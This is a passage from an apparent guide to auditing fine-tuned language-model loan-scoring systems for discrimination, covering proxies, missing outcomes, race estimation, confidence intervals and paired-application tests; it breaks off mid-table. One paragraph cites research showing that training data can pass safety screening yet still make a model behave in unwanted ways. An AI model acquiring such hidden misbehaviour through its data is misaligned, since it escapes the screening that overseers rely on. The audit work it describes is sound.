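| Base model | Exact version; developer's bias tests | Ask the base and fine-tuned models who is likely to repay, and compare the probabilities for each group |
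| Labels | Definition of default; payment histories; any past decisions used as labels | Rebuild a sample of labels and check that similar payment records got the same label in both groups |
| Refused applicants | Their applications; any outcomes the lender assigned to them | Count missing outcomes by group; retrain with and without the assigned ones |
| Proxies | All inputs, including free text | Predict the protected characteristic from the permitted inputs |
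| Sampling | Source and date of each record; rules for leaving records out | Count loans and defaults by group; compare error rates on loans not used in training |
| Training objective and format | Training code and settings; text template; results for discarded versions | Retrain with a different objective, template or random seed, and compare the gaps |
| Cut-off | Stored scores; the document that justified the choice | Recalculate approval rates and expected losses at other cut-offs |
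| Internal tests | Test data, results, dates and recipients | Repeat the tests on applicants in their natural proportions |

### Labels and missing outcomes

A lender can train a model on its staff's past decisions or on borrowers' repayment records. If the labels are past approvals and refusals, the model learns to imitate the staff, and repeating their prejudices improves its measured accuracy. An auditor can check these labels by comparing past decisions on applicants with similar incomes, debts and payment histories.

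The example lender uses repayment as its label, which is better but still depends on choices, such as how many missed payments count as a default. If staff gave struggling borrowers from group A more time to pay, fewer of them would appear in the data as defaulters, and the model would underestimate group A's risk.

Refused applicants have no repayment outcome, so if the lender trains its next adapter on this year's applications, it will have no label for 48% of group B and 40% of group A. The remaining applicants are a filtered sample. If staff used to demand more of group B, the group B borrowers in the data would be unusually safe, and the model might underestimate the risk of ordinary applicants from that group or have too few examples to judge them well. The auditor can't tell from the loan table alone whether the model overestimates or underestimates their risk.

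Some lenders estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. If the estimates come from an old scorecard, the new model learns that scorecard's predictions for people whose repayment was never observed. Loans to people whom the model would have refused, for instance in a small random trial, provide better evidence. Manual overrides also produce such loans, but staff presumably picked those applicants because they looked promising.

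### Proxies and uneven samples

To look for proxies, the auditor trains a second model to predict the protected characteristic from the inputs that the credit model is allowed to use. The auditor might train it on 80% of the applications and test it on the rest. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Here it equals the probability that this second model gives a randomly chosen applicant from group B a higher "group B" score than a randomly chosen applicant from group A. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

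At the example lender, the separate model should use the same text as the credit model, because a test on the numerical fields alone would miss wording that indicates an applicant's group. If the AUC is 0.80 with applicants' written explanations and 0.62 without them, most of the information about group membership comes from the explanations.

A high AUC shows that information about group membership is available, but not that the credit model uses it or that using the input is unjustified. Income, for example, may help to predict both race and default. Auditors can also check whether the input predicts default among applicants of the same group. If it predicts default overall but not within either group, it is useful to the lender because it identifies the group.

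Deleting the protected characteristic leaves its proxies in the data. When Liu and colleagues removed sex from the income data they gave to GPT-3.5, which they had not fine-tuned, the gap in favourable predictions between women and men fell from 39.9 to 28.7 points. The remaining inputs included marital status and family relationship.

A model can also do badly on groups with few loans, because training usually minimises the average error and a small group has little effect on that average. FinRegLab notes that about a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history, and that low-income consumers, younger adults and households of colour are overrepresented among them. The auditor should count defaults as well as loans. If the example lender has 3,000 loans to group B and 5% defaulted, the model has only 150 defaults from which to learn about risk in that group.

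### The objective, the cut-off and the lender's own tests

The training objective determines which errors count most. Cen and Alur cite Facebook, which around 2017 weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. This amplified emotional content, and the company's staff later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Similarly, if a lender penalises a model more for missing a default than for refusing a reliable borrower, the model will refuse more applicants. The extra refusals will fall mostly on whichever group has more applicants near the cut-off.

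The template used to present each record as text is also part of the design. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) prompted ten language models with loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Presenting the same facts in different formats changed accuracy and the gaps between men and women, and some formats that improved accuracy widened the gaps. The researchers did not fine-tune the models on these loans, so an auditor would have to repeat the comparison on the lender's own model.

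The lender can change the cut-off without retraining the model. Suppose the example lender would approve 45% of group A and 34% of group B if it accepted only applicants with a default risk below 15%, and 70% of group A and 65% of group B if it raised the cut-off to 25%. The approval gap would be 11 percentage points at 15% and 5 at 25%, compared with 8 at the current 20%. The lender should be able to explain why it chose 20%, and auditors can use the expected losses at each cut-off to judge its explanation.

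The lender's own tests may understate disparities between groups. On the income data, Li and colleagues compared a sample in its natural proportions with one they had balanced by group and outcome. The average gap in favourable predictions was 138.4% larger in the natural sample. A lender that tests its model on a balanced sample could therefore report less than half of the real gap.

A lender can have a long compliance file without having looked hard for discrimination. In *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study, many participants described fair-lending work as an exercise in justifying existing models to regulators. One participant's firm often did not test models built on standard credit data, because it was confident it could defend them as common practice. Auditors can learn more from the dates and recipients of test results than from the length of the file, especially in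 a US case that depends on intent.

### Why the data cannot settle the question

Models trained on the same data can differ in how they treat groups. Cen and Alur therefore consider access to training data insufficient for a rigorous audit, although they think reviewing it encourages better practice. Li and colleagues found race gaps that an auditor with only the data could not have predicted. After fine-tuning on the same reoffending data, the gap was 43.2 points for GPT-4o-mini and 22.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, with accuracy of about 67% and 64% respectively.

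In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model behave in unwanted ways, so screening the data for suspicious content is not enough. A skewed label or a strong proxy is a possible cause of discrimination, and the auditor has to test the model itself to see whether it had any effect.

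### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

If many models can be built from the same data, some may predict default about as well as the lender's model but with a smaller gap between groups. Such a model is called a less discriminatory alternative, and it matters wherever the law covers unintended effects, as in US housing cases and in the EU.

To look for one, the auditor needs the loan data, the base model, the training code and the ability to retrain. At the example lender, a search could go as follows:

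1. Before training anything, agree on the measures, such as expected losses and the approval gap, and set aside two samples of loans for testing.
2. Train many versions with different random seeds, inputs, text templates, example weights and adapter sizes.
3. Choose a cut-off for each version so that all of them approve the same total number of applicants in the first sample.
4. Discard any version that another beats on both measures.
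5. Test the remaining versions on the second sample, because the best of many versions may owe part of its result to luck.

Retraining an adapter can be cheap. Li and colleagues used datasets of up to about 49,000 records, and each run took 1.1 hours and cost $8.32 on average. At that price, 100 versions would cost around $800, though a large lender with a bigger model would pay more.

The search can also include different families of models, a comparison that *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes and illustrates with mortgage lending. A conventional scorecard is an obvious candidate for the example lender. Fine-tuned language models had no significant fairness advantage over conventional models in the tests by Li and colleagues, so a lender should have to show what it gains from using a fine-tuned language model.

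The hardest question is how much accuracy a lender must give up to narrow the gap between groups. Some firms described in *The Fair Lending Model* accept no loss of accuracy, which rules out even a model that would narrow the gap substantially for a trivial loss. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) finds no consistent answer in US statutes, case law or regulatory guidance. It also addresses the common objection that a search could go on forever because the next model might always be fairer. In response, it proposes a statistical procedure for estimating the value of further searching, which a firm could use to show that it had searched enough, although someone must still decide how much a smaller gap is worth.

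### A study of 20,000 loan applications

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) estimates the cost of reducing gaps between groups. It uses 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. The lender did not record ethnicity, so the study used surnames and postcodes to estimate which applicants belonged to a disadvantaged group, about 23% of the total. The study then tried a different method of reducing bias on each of three models.

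| Model | Method | AUC before and after | Approval ratio before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reweighing | 0.734, 0.723 | 0.67, 0.85 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Adversarial debiasing | 0.783, 0.765 | 0.61, 0.84 |
| Small neural network | Reject option | 0.792, 0.774 | 0.58, 0.81 |

For a credit model, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The logistic regression's AUC was 0.011 lower, so it would put about 11 fewer of every 1,000 such pairs in the right order. The AUC covers all possible cut-offs, so this difference doesn't measure how much money the lender would lose at the cut-off it uses.

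Reweighing makes some training examples count more than others, so that the outcome no longer depends on the group in the weighted data. An example from group g with outcome y gets the weight

w(g, y) = P(g) · P(y) / P(g, y),

where P(g) and P(y) are the shares of the data with that group and that outcome, and P(g, y) is the share with both. Suppose the example lender has 7,000 loans to group A, of which 10% defaulted, and 3,000 to group B, of which 20% defaulted. The overall default rate is 13%. Each default in group A gets a weight of 0.13 / 0.10 = 1.3, and each default in group B a weight of 0.13 / 0.20 = 0.65. Repaid loans get weights of about 0.97 in group A and 1.09 in group B. In the weighted data, both groups default at 13%.

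To apply this to an adapter, the lender multiplies each example's error by its weight during training. If group B's higher default rate is real, the model may underestimate it, leaving its scores miscalibrated. In the United States, a lender may worry that using group membership in training counts as disparate treatment.

Of the other methods, adversarial debiasing penalises the credit model during training if a second model can recover the applicant's group from it. The reject option is applied after training and changes some decisions near the cut-off to reduce the gap between groups.

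None of the three models in the study is a fine-tuned general model, and the figures of 0.85 and 1.1 points are for the logistic regression. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that a similar method, resampling the training data, helped GPT-3.5 less than it helped conventional models. But in 2026, Li and colleagues altered the data in other ways before fine-tuning and cut the gap in favourable predictions by about 40% on average for both of their language models, while accuracy fell by a little over 2%.

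The study's numbers also conflict. It reports that the logistic regression approved 11.4% of the disadvantaged group and 17.1% of everyone else, which gives the ratio of 0.67. It also reports that the model approved 69.3% of the reliable applicants outside the disadvantaged group. Because the data contain so few defaults, that would put the overall approval rate outside the disadvantaged group above 55%, not at 17.1%. The reported approval rates average about 16%, close to the default rate, so the study may have counted predicted defaults as approvals, in which case 0.67 is not an approval ratio.

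According to the paper's text, the model did not use group membership, but the table of coefficients includes it, with a sizeable effect on predicted default. If the table is right, the gap does not come from proxies alone. Every application in the data also has a repayment outcome, which refused applicants cannot have, so the sample seems to contain only people who got loans. The code is available on request, but the lender's data are confidential, and without them an outsider cannot establish which of the figures are wrong.

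## Measuring differences between groups in lending decisions

An auditor needs a lender's decision records to find out whether it approves one group less often than another, and by how much. Training data and development records can suggest why such a gap might exist. The auditor decides which applicants to count and obtains their decision records, with a group label for each person. The auditor then calculates the gap in approval rates, with its margin of error, before comparing applicants of similar credit risk.

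### Choosing the applicants and the records

The size of the gap depends on who counts as an applicant. The example lender might leave out people who withdrew or never sent a payslip. But if staff help group A complete their forms and let group B's lapse, leaving out incomplete applications hides some of the unequal treatment. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) examined cases in which US lenders refused minority applicants and credit risk did not explain the refusal. The lenders often cited incomplete applications or problems with verification.

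Some people give up before they apply. Bhutta and colleagues looked for signs that lenders discouraged minority borrowers at this stage and found no clear evidence. They needed a separate mortgage database because application records do not include people who never apply.

The auditor should decide how to count applications before seeing any results. For example, the audit might cover every personal loan application in one calendar year and count repeat applications from the same person as one. For each application, the auditor needs the text the model received, the adapter version, the default probability, the cut-off in force, the final decision and any change by a reviewer. If the lender replaced its adapter in June, the auditor should calculate the gap between groups separately for each version, because combining results from a fair model and an unfair one can make the overall gap look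 unremarkable. The auditor can also use the model's outputs and the final decisions to measure the gap before and after human review.

### The margin of error and the sample size

Some gap will usually appear by chance, even if a lender treats both groups alike. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true gaps that are reasonably compatible with the data:

gap ± 1.96 × √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B],

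where p_A and p_B are the approval rates and n_A and n_B the numbers of applicants. With 1,000 applicants in each group at the example lender, the interval is 8 ± 4.3 points, or 3.7 to 12.3. It excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The interval is useful even if the auditor has every application from the year, because a slightly different set of people could have applied.

An auditor can work out in advance how many records to request. By convention, auditors often accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists (the power). The number of applicants needed in each group is then

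n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%.

For approval rates of 60% and 52%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4896 / 0.0064, or about 600 applicants per group. For 60% and 58%, it gives 7.85 × 0.4836 / 0.0004, or about 9,500 per group. Detecting a gap a quarter as large takes about 16 times as many applicants because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

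Extra applicants from a large group only partly make up for a shortage in a small one. If the example lender has four applicants from group A for each one from group B, the auditor needs about 380 from group B and 1,520 from group A. Even with unlimited applicants from group A, the auditor would still need about 300 from group B.

Showing that a gap exceeds some tolerance takes more data than showing that it exceeds zero. To distinguish the example lender's 8-point gap from a tolerance of 5 points, the auditor replaces 0.08 in the denominator with 0.03 and needs about 4,300 applicants per group. With a million applicants per group, even a gap of 0.2 points would be statistically significant. Auditors should therefore report the size of the gap and its confidence interval, not just whether it is statistically significant.

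### Comparing applicants of similar credit risk

A gap in approval rates may come from differences in credit risk. The usual check is a regression that predicts approval from group membership and risk factors such as income, debts and credit history. The coefficient on group membership estimates the approval gap between members of different groups who are alike on those factors.

Accounting for applicants' finances can greatly change the measured difference between groups. In 2018 and 2019, US mortgage lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. Bhutta and colleagues had confidential data on credit scores, debt payments relative to income, and loan size relative to property value, as well as the recommendations of automated underwriting systems that cannot use race. After they accounted for all of these, the difference in refusal rates between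 Black and White applicants was 2 percentage points. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s had found a difference of about 8 points.

The remaining 2 points may still overstate unequal treatment, because a regression can only account for factors in the data. If lenders consider savings, and savings differ between groups but are missing from the data, the regression attributes their effect to race. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Bhutta and colleagues found two signs of this bias. The automated recommendations still differed by race after the researchers controlled for the risk factors they could see, so the systems must have used other factors. Lenders with the loosest standards also had almost no unexplained gap.

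Controlling for more factors can cause the opposite error, included-variable bias. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, illustrate it with *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case. The employer required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with the job. Controlling for diplomas in a regression would have reduced the measured racial gap and made the disputed requirement look harmless.

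Suppose the example lender's applicants live in two districts, and its model approves 64% of people from the first and 44% from the second, regardless of group.

| | Live in district 1 | Live in district 2 | Approved in district 1 | Approved in district 2 | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 64% | 44% | 60% |
| Group B | 40% | 60% | 64% | 44% | 52% |

The gap is 8 points overall and zero within each district, so a regression that controls for district would show no evidence of discrimination. That conclusion is justified only if people in district 2 are worse credit risks. If they repay just as often, the lender is refusing people because of where they live, and controlling for district hides the resulting gap.

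Jung and colleagues propose a way to use such factors only as far as they predict risk. The auditor first estimates each applicant's risk of default from all the available information, including group membership. A second regression then uses only that estimate and the group:

log-odds of approval = θ(group) + g(risk),

where g is a flexible curve and θ captures the remaining difference between groups. If district does not predict default, it has no effect on the risk estimates, and the 8-point gap stays visible. Finally, the auditor calculates how strong an unrecorded risk factor would have to be to explain the result. Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops in New York. Among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than White people, and the difference was much larger than in a standard regression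 with every factor included.

At the example lender, the auditor must not use the model's own default probability as the measure of risk. Applicants with the same default probability get the same decision, except in borderline cases, so comparing them would show almost no gap between groups even if the model had learned to overestimate group B's risk.

The auditor should also check the score's calibration by comparing the groups' default rates within narrow score bands. A chapter of an online textbook, *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring*, does this with simulated borrowers. In the riskiest tenth of scores, 65.0% of one group and 73.3% of the other defaulted. That band held only 117 people from the first group and 243 from the second, so chance could explain the difference. A real check therefore needs many loans.

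The same chapter applies regression to interest rates, which matter because a lender can approve two groups equally often but charge one of them more. The simulation added a surcharge of 0.30 percentage points for one group. The raw difference in rates was 0.68 points, and the regression estimate of the surcharge was 0.29 points after controlling for risk. The estimate was close because the simulated data contained every risk factor that affected the rate, which an auditor can't assume about a lender's records.

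The factors an auditor should control for depend partly on the legal question. Bhutta and colleagues looked for disparate treatment and expressly left out disparate impact. They note that some lenders set stricter standards than the automated systems recommend. Such standards can burden minority applicants even if lenders apply them to everyone, and may be hard to justify where the government bears most of the credit risk.

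### Refused applicants and missing outcomes

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) sets aside the approval gap as the easy case because it requires no repayment data. The equal opportunity gap and calibration require repayment data, which doesn't exist for refused applicants. An auditor who calculates these measures from approved borrowers alone will miss any unfairness among refused applicants.

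Data that leaves out rejected applications can omit most applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the US online lender LendingClub, which made 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications, or 86% of the total. The amount recorded for a rejected application is what the person requested, while the amount recorded for a loan can be a lower figure that the lender settled on. An auditor who matches applicants on loan amount may therefore be comparing people who requested different amounts.

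An auditor can calculate the range of possible values for the equal opportunity gap. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants per group, 540 of the 600 approved borrowers in group A and 468 of the 520 in group B repaid. If every refused applicant in group A would have repaid, the approval rate among its reliable applicants was 540/940, or 57%. If none would have, it was 100%. For group B, the range is 49% to 100%. The gap, group A's rate minus group B's, could therefore be anywhere from −43 to +51 percentage points.

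Assumptions about refused applicants narrow the range. If between 35% and 60% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid, the gap is between −4.4 and 17.5 points. If the share is also the same in both groups, the gap is between 5.8 and 7.3 points. But an auditor testing for discrimination has little reason to assume equal shares, because a lender that holds group B to a higher standard turns away better applicants from that group. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops such ranges. It adds that an auditor who compares a model with the best achievable one must make the same assumption about missing outcomes for both.

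Reject inference, which fills in the missing outcomes, does not remove the difficulty. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 credit applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The paper reproduces an earlier correction for the missing outcomes, which its author helped to write, and concludes that the data cannot determine the quantity the correction is meant to estimate.

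Economists use "outcome test" to mean a comparison of repayment rates among the borrowers a lender approved. If those from group B repay more often than those from group A, the lender may have held group B to a higher standard. Jung and colleagues show how this test can fail. Suppose White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants either 99% or 50%. A bank that approves everyone with at least a 90% chance applies one standard to all, yet its Black borrowers repay 99% of the time and its White borrowers 95%. The test wrongly suggests discrimination because it compares averages, while the lender's standard affects only people near the cut-off.

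### Estimating race from names and addresses

The standard way to estimate race when a lender has not recorded it is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′),

where P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, P(g | r) is the share of everyone in group r who lives in area g, and the sum runs over all groups r′. Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 70% to group A. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.1% of all group B members and 0.02% of all group A members. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is then 0.3 × 0.001 / (0.3 × 0.001 + 0.7 × 0.0002), or 68%.

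The CFPB relied on such estimates in a 2013 case against Ally Bank and in other car-loan cases up to 2016, and critics questioned whether the estimates were accurate enough. Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, who had stated their race when they registered. Of the 433,825 Black voters, the method labelled 65% as Black and 32% as White. Its labels were correct for 74% of the voters it labelled as Black and 86% of those it labelled as White.

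Errors like these mix the groups and usually shrink the gap between them. If 74% of the people labelled as group B at the example lender belong to it, 86% of those labelled as group A belong to that group, and the errors have nothing to do with the loan decisions, the 8-point gap will appear as

8 × (0.74 + 0.86 − 1) = 4.8 points.

To detect it, the auditor would need about 1,700 applicants per group instead of 600.

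Errors in estimated race are often related to the decisions, which can make the gap look too large. Xin and colleagues compared car insurance premiums in the same state. Based on the race voters had stated, the average premium was $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. Based on estimated race, it was $3.42 higher. The method tends to assign people to the predominant group in their area, so it probably counted many Black voters in mostly White areas with lower premiums as White. The effect may be smaller in lending, because the premiums in this study varied only by area, age and sex, which gave location an unusually large role.

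The measured gap also depends on how an auditor uses the probabilities. A common approach, weighting, counts an applicant with a 68% probability of belonging to group B as 0.68 of a group B applicant. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) explains that this generally understates gaps. It cites an analysis of small-business loan applications in which weighting with BISG gave a gap of 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 points using estimates of race from images.

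The three researchers, all at the company Stratyfy, recommend regressing approval on the probabilities instead. Suppose the example lender approves 59.2% of applicants who have a 10% probability of belonging to group B and 52.8% of those with a 90% probability. A straight line through these points gives approval rates of 60% at a probability of 0% and 52% at a probability of 100%, which recovers the 8-point gap.

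Fisher and colleagues tested this on 54,248 mortgage applications from Los Angeles, where the lenders had recorded race. The approval rate for Black applicants was 86.9% of the rate for White applicants. Weighting with standard census figures typically missed this ratio by 10.6 points. Regression, with the census figures adjusted for applicants' incomes, missed it by 2.2. All the simpler methods made the lenders look fairer than they were. The public data contain no surnames, however, so the researchers generated them at random to match each applicant's race. The method requires that surnames have no effect of their own on approval. Generating them at random guaranteed this, but it may not be true of real applications.

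That requirement is a particular problem for a fine-tuned language model. The regression method assumes that, among people of the same race, neither surname nor address affects approval. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) offers a related method that allows the address to matter but still assumes that the surname doesn't. If the example lender's text template includes the applicant's name and the name affects the model's output, that assumption fails in the case an auditor most wants to catch. The auditor should read the template before choosing a method. Without such assumptions, names and addresses generally give only a range for the gap, as *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) demonstrates.

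### How reduced data affect an audit

Lenders may give auditors less than their full records, to protect customers' privacy or for other reasons. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits to find out which reductions in data harm an audit most. They used two public datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, for whom they trained a model to predict reoffending within three years. The other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York, for whom the model predicted public health insurance coverage. They compared racial groups in both datasets. They trained each model on 70% of the data, audited it on the rest, and repeated this over 100 random splits. They also created versions of the datasets with very large gaps between groups by reassigning people from one group to another.

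The simulated auditors had one of three kinds of access.

| Scenario | What the auditor receives | A comparable real audit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Counts of right and wrong predictions for each group | Dutch childcare benefits, 2021 |
| B | Individual records, with the model's outputs or the ability to query it | ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a US reoffending score, 2016 |
| C | Individual records without outputs, plus the type of model and its settings | La Quadrature du Net's audit of a French benefit-fraud model, 2023 |

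An auditor can produce evidence of discrimination from counts alone. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm that the Dutch tax administration used to detect fraud in childcare benefits. The institute could not query the model and had only group totals of past decisions, not individual records, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

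In tests by Zaccour and colleagues, a true gap of 7 points appeared in the wrong direction in over 10% of samples of 1,000 records and 25% of samples of 500. The standard formula implies only about 1% for 1,000 records split evenly between two groups. The difference is probably because they retrained the model for every split and resampled the records again within each one, so their estimates vary for more reasons than the choice of applicants. An auditor of one fixed model should face less uncertainty, but still has no good reason to trust a sample of 500 records.

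In scenario C, the auditor has to use most of the records to train a copy of the model, which leaves only the rest for the audit. When the audit itself used as many records as in scenario B, the results were about as reliable. However, the auditor would have needed about 160% more records in total to get reliable results for the parole data. The auditor also needs accurate information about the original model to copy it. Copying the example lender's model would require the base model, the text template and the training settings as well as the loans.

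Missing inputs affect the estimated gap if the auditor has to run the records through the model. The estimates became unreliable after the researchers removed the five to seven least important inputs from the parole data, or the two or three least important from the insurance data. Where the true gap was large, missing inputs made it look smaller. If the lender supplies the model's original outputs, removing inputs from the file does not change the measured gap, but the auditor can no longer compare applicants of similar risk.

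Missing data for one group can also distort measured disparities. Zaccour and colleagues deleted values from the five most important inputs, but only for the disadvantaged group. This created an apparent disparity where the model had treated the groups alike, and slightly reduced the measured disparity where it was large. When 1% of the values were deleted, only 72% of estimates fell within the normal range in scenario B and 25% in scenario C.

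Of the two privacy techniques in the study, differential privacy worked well. It adds random noise to published totals so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. A lower value of the parameter ε means more noise. In this study, the noise changed each count by an average of 1/ε people, which is 2 people at ε = 0.5 and 20 at ε = 0.05. Totals were reliable down to an ε of about 0.5 with 1,000 records, and down to about 0.05 with more than 5,000. The noise adds to the uncertainty that already comes from a small sample, so the auditor needs to know both ε and the number of people in each group.

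The other technique, synthetic data, failed. It uses a program that learns the statistical patterns in real records and generates similar records for artificial people. Zaccour and colleagues tried four such programs, and all of them hid disparities. Data from one, PrivBayes, always made the groups look equal, even when the true gap was very large. Auditors measuring a gap should not accept synthetic applicants in place of real ones.

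Neither case study involved lending or a fine-tuned model, and the simulated auditors knew everyone's race and true outcome, which auditors of personal loans rarely know. The results for the approval gap should carry over best, because auditors can measure it without knowing outcomes. Noisy totals would also suit a European lender that is allowed to hold data on ethnic origin but not to share them. The auditor would have to trust the lender to count correctly, and could not control for credit risk unless the lender also broke the totals down by risk.

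### Testing one application at a time

An auditor who can query the model can collect evidence gradually and stop once the answer is clear. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for this because repeating it after every reply and stopping at the first significant result raises the risk of a false alarm well above 5%.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, use a test designed for the purpose. After each query, the auditor calculates

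Λ = log (highest likelihood with a gap above 5 points / highest likelihood with a gap of at most 5 points),

where the likelihood is the probability of the replies so far under given approval rates. If Λ reaches 2.77, the auditor reports a violation. If it falls to −1.56, the auditor reports compliance. Otherwise the queries continue, up to 4,000. These limits come from a simpler classical test, and the researchers do not promise exact error rates for them.

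The experiments used models that predict high incomes from two US datasets. A prediction of high income stood in for an approval, and the comparison was between men and women. The auditor saw the decisions alone, the scores (probabilities between 0 and 1) or the logits. A logit is the number a model computes just before converting it to a probability p, and equals log(p / (1 − p)). The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs.

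| Data and model | True gap, in points | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, well trained | 9.2 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| California, briefly trained | 8.9 | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 |
| Adult, well trained | 17.2 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Adult, briefly trained | 17.1 | 215 | 114 | 75 |

Logits reduced the number of queries by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5. Scores roughly halved it on the Adult data but hardly helped on the California data, where the gaps were closer to the 5-point tolerance. For the equal opportunity gap, richer outputs had no consistent advantage. On the California data, scores cut the queries by more than half, but tests with logits were often inconclusive. On the Adult data, most runs were inconclusive at every level of access.

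A test on scores or logits compares group averages instead of approval rates, and the averages can differ even when the approval rates are the same. The test also needs its own tolerance, because a 5-point difference in approval rates does not correspond to any fixed difference in logits. Part of the saving from using scores or logits may depend on where the auditor sets this tolerance.

Stopping early also made the audit less conclusive. On the California data, the test using only decisions correctly reported a violation in 75% of runs for one model and 70% for the other, and the rest were inconclusive. An auditor who always used all 4,000 queries would have been right in 100% of runs for the first model and 95% for the second. The example lender's 8-point gap is closer to the tolerance than any gap in the table, so an auditor who sees only decisions would probably need several thousand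 queries, each with a realistic application and a group label.

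## Testing with paired applications

Decision records can show a gap between two groups that the recorded risk factors do not explain, but a risk factor missing from the records may be the cause. A paired-application test avoids this problem because the auditor writes both applications in each pair and makes them identical except for a signal of a protected characteristic, such as the applicant's name. The auditor then compares the decisions, which requires only black-box access to the model. Decisions that change systematically with the signal are strong evidence of disparate treatment, the only kind of discrimination that the CFPB still recognises under ECOA.

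### From job applications to language models

Economists developed the method to study employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. They reported in 2004 that résumés with typically White names received 50% more calls than those with typically Black names, a difference of about 3.2 percentage points. In a larger experiment published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Gao, Jiang and Yan summarise both experiments in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) and repeat the design with language models in place of employers.

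An employer who receives two identical résumés will probably notice, so researchers have to vary them and compare averages. A language model normally keeps no memory between requests, so an auditor can submit the same file twice under different names. Cook and Kazinnik (2024), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, add that a model run without random sampling always gives the same output for the same input. Any difference within a pair must then come from the detail the auditor changed.

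### Building and submitting the pairs

At the example lender, the test could go as follows:

1. Prepare realistic files, with incomes, debts, bank statements and written explanations like those of real applicants. Include many files near the 20% cut-off, because a name is unlikely to change the decision on someone with a 2% risk of default.
2. Make two versions of each file that differ only in the signal.
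3. Submit every version as a separate application, in random order, to the full deployed system. Record the default probability, the model's decision and the final decision after any human review.
4. Count the pairs in which the lender approved only one version, and how many of these favour each group.

Names are the usual signal, but *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that names associated with a race also suggest social class and differ in familiarity, and that no test based on names can fully separate these effects. Using many names for each group at least prevents one odd name from deciding the result. Stating the characteristic removes the ambiguity but makes the application less realistic, since US lenders are generally not allowed to ask about race outside mortgage lending.

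Dialect is a subtler signal of race. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models described African Americans positively when the prompt named the group, but made highly negative associations when only dialect indicated race. But changing the dialect also changes how formal an application sounds, so a lender could argue that its model reacted to style rather than race.

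The auditor has to change the signal of group membership everywhere it occurs. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, inserted payments from named people into bank statements. When the payer had a non-English name, the agents classified the money as foreign in 74.0% of cases. If a lender discounts foreign income, this classification could lead it to reject the applicant. A test that changed only the name at the top of the form would miss this effect.

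The auditor also needs to know what the model receives. If the example lender's template leaves out the name, swapping names cannot change the score, but it may still influence the staff member who handles borderline cases. Staff may recognise duplicates, so the two versions should go to different reviewers or arrive weeks apart. An outsider can rarely run these tests through the lender's website, because a fictitious applicant would fail the identity and credit checks. The lender usually has to provide a test channel, and the auditor must check that it uses the same system as real applications.

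### Counting the decisions that flip

Suppose the auditor submits 1,500 pairs to the example lender. The files are weaker than average, so the system approves only about 27% of them.

| | Approved under group B name | Refused under group B name |
|---|---|---|
| Approved under group A name | 376 | 40 |
| Refused under group A name | 18 | 1,066 |

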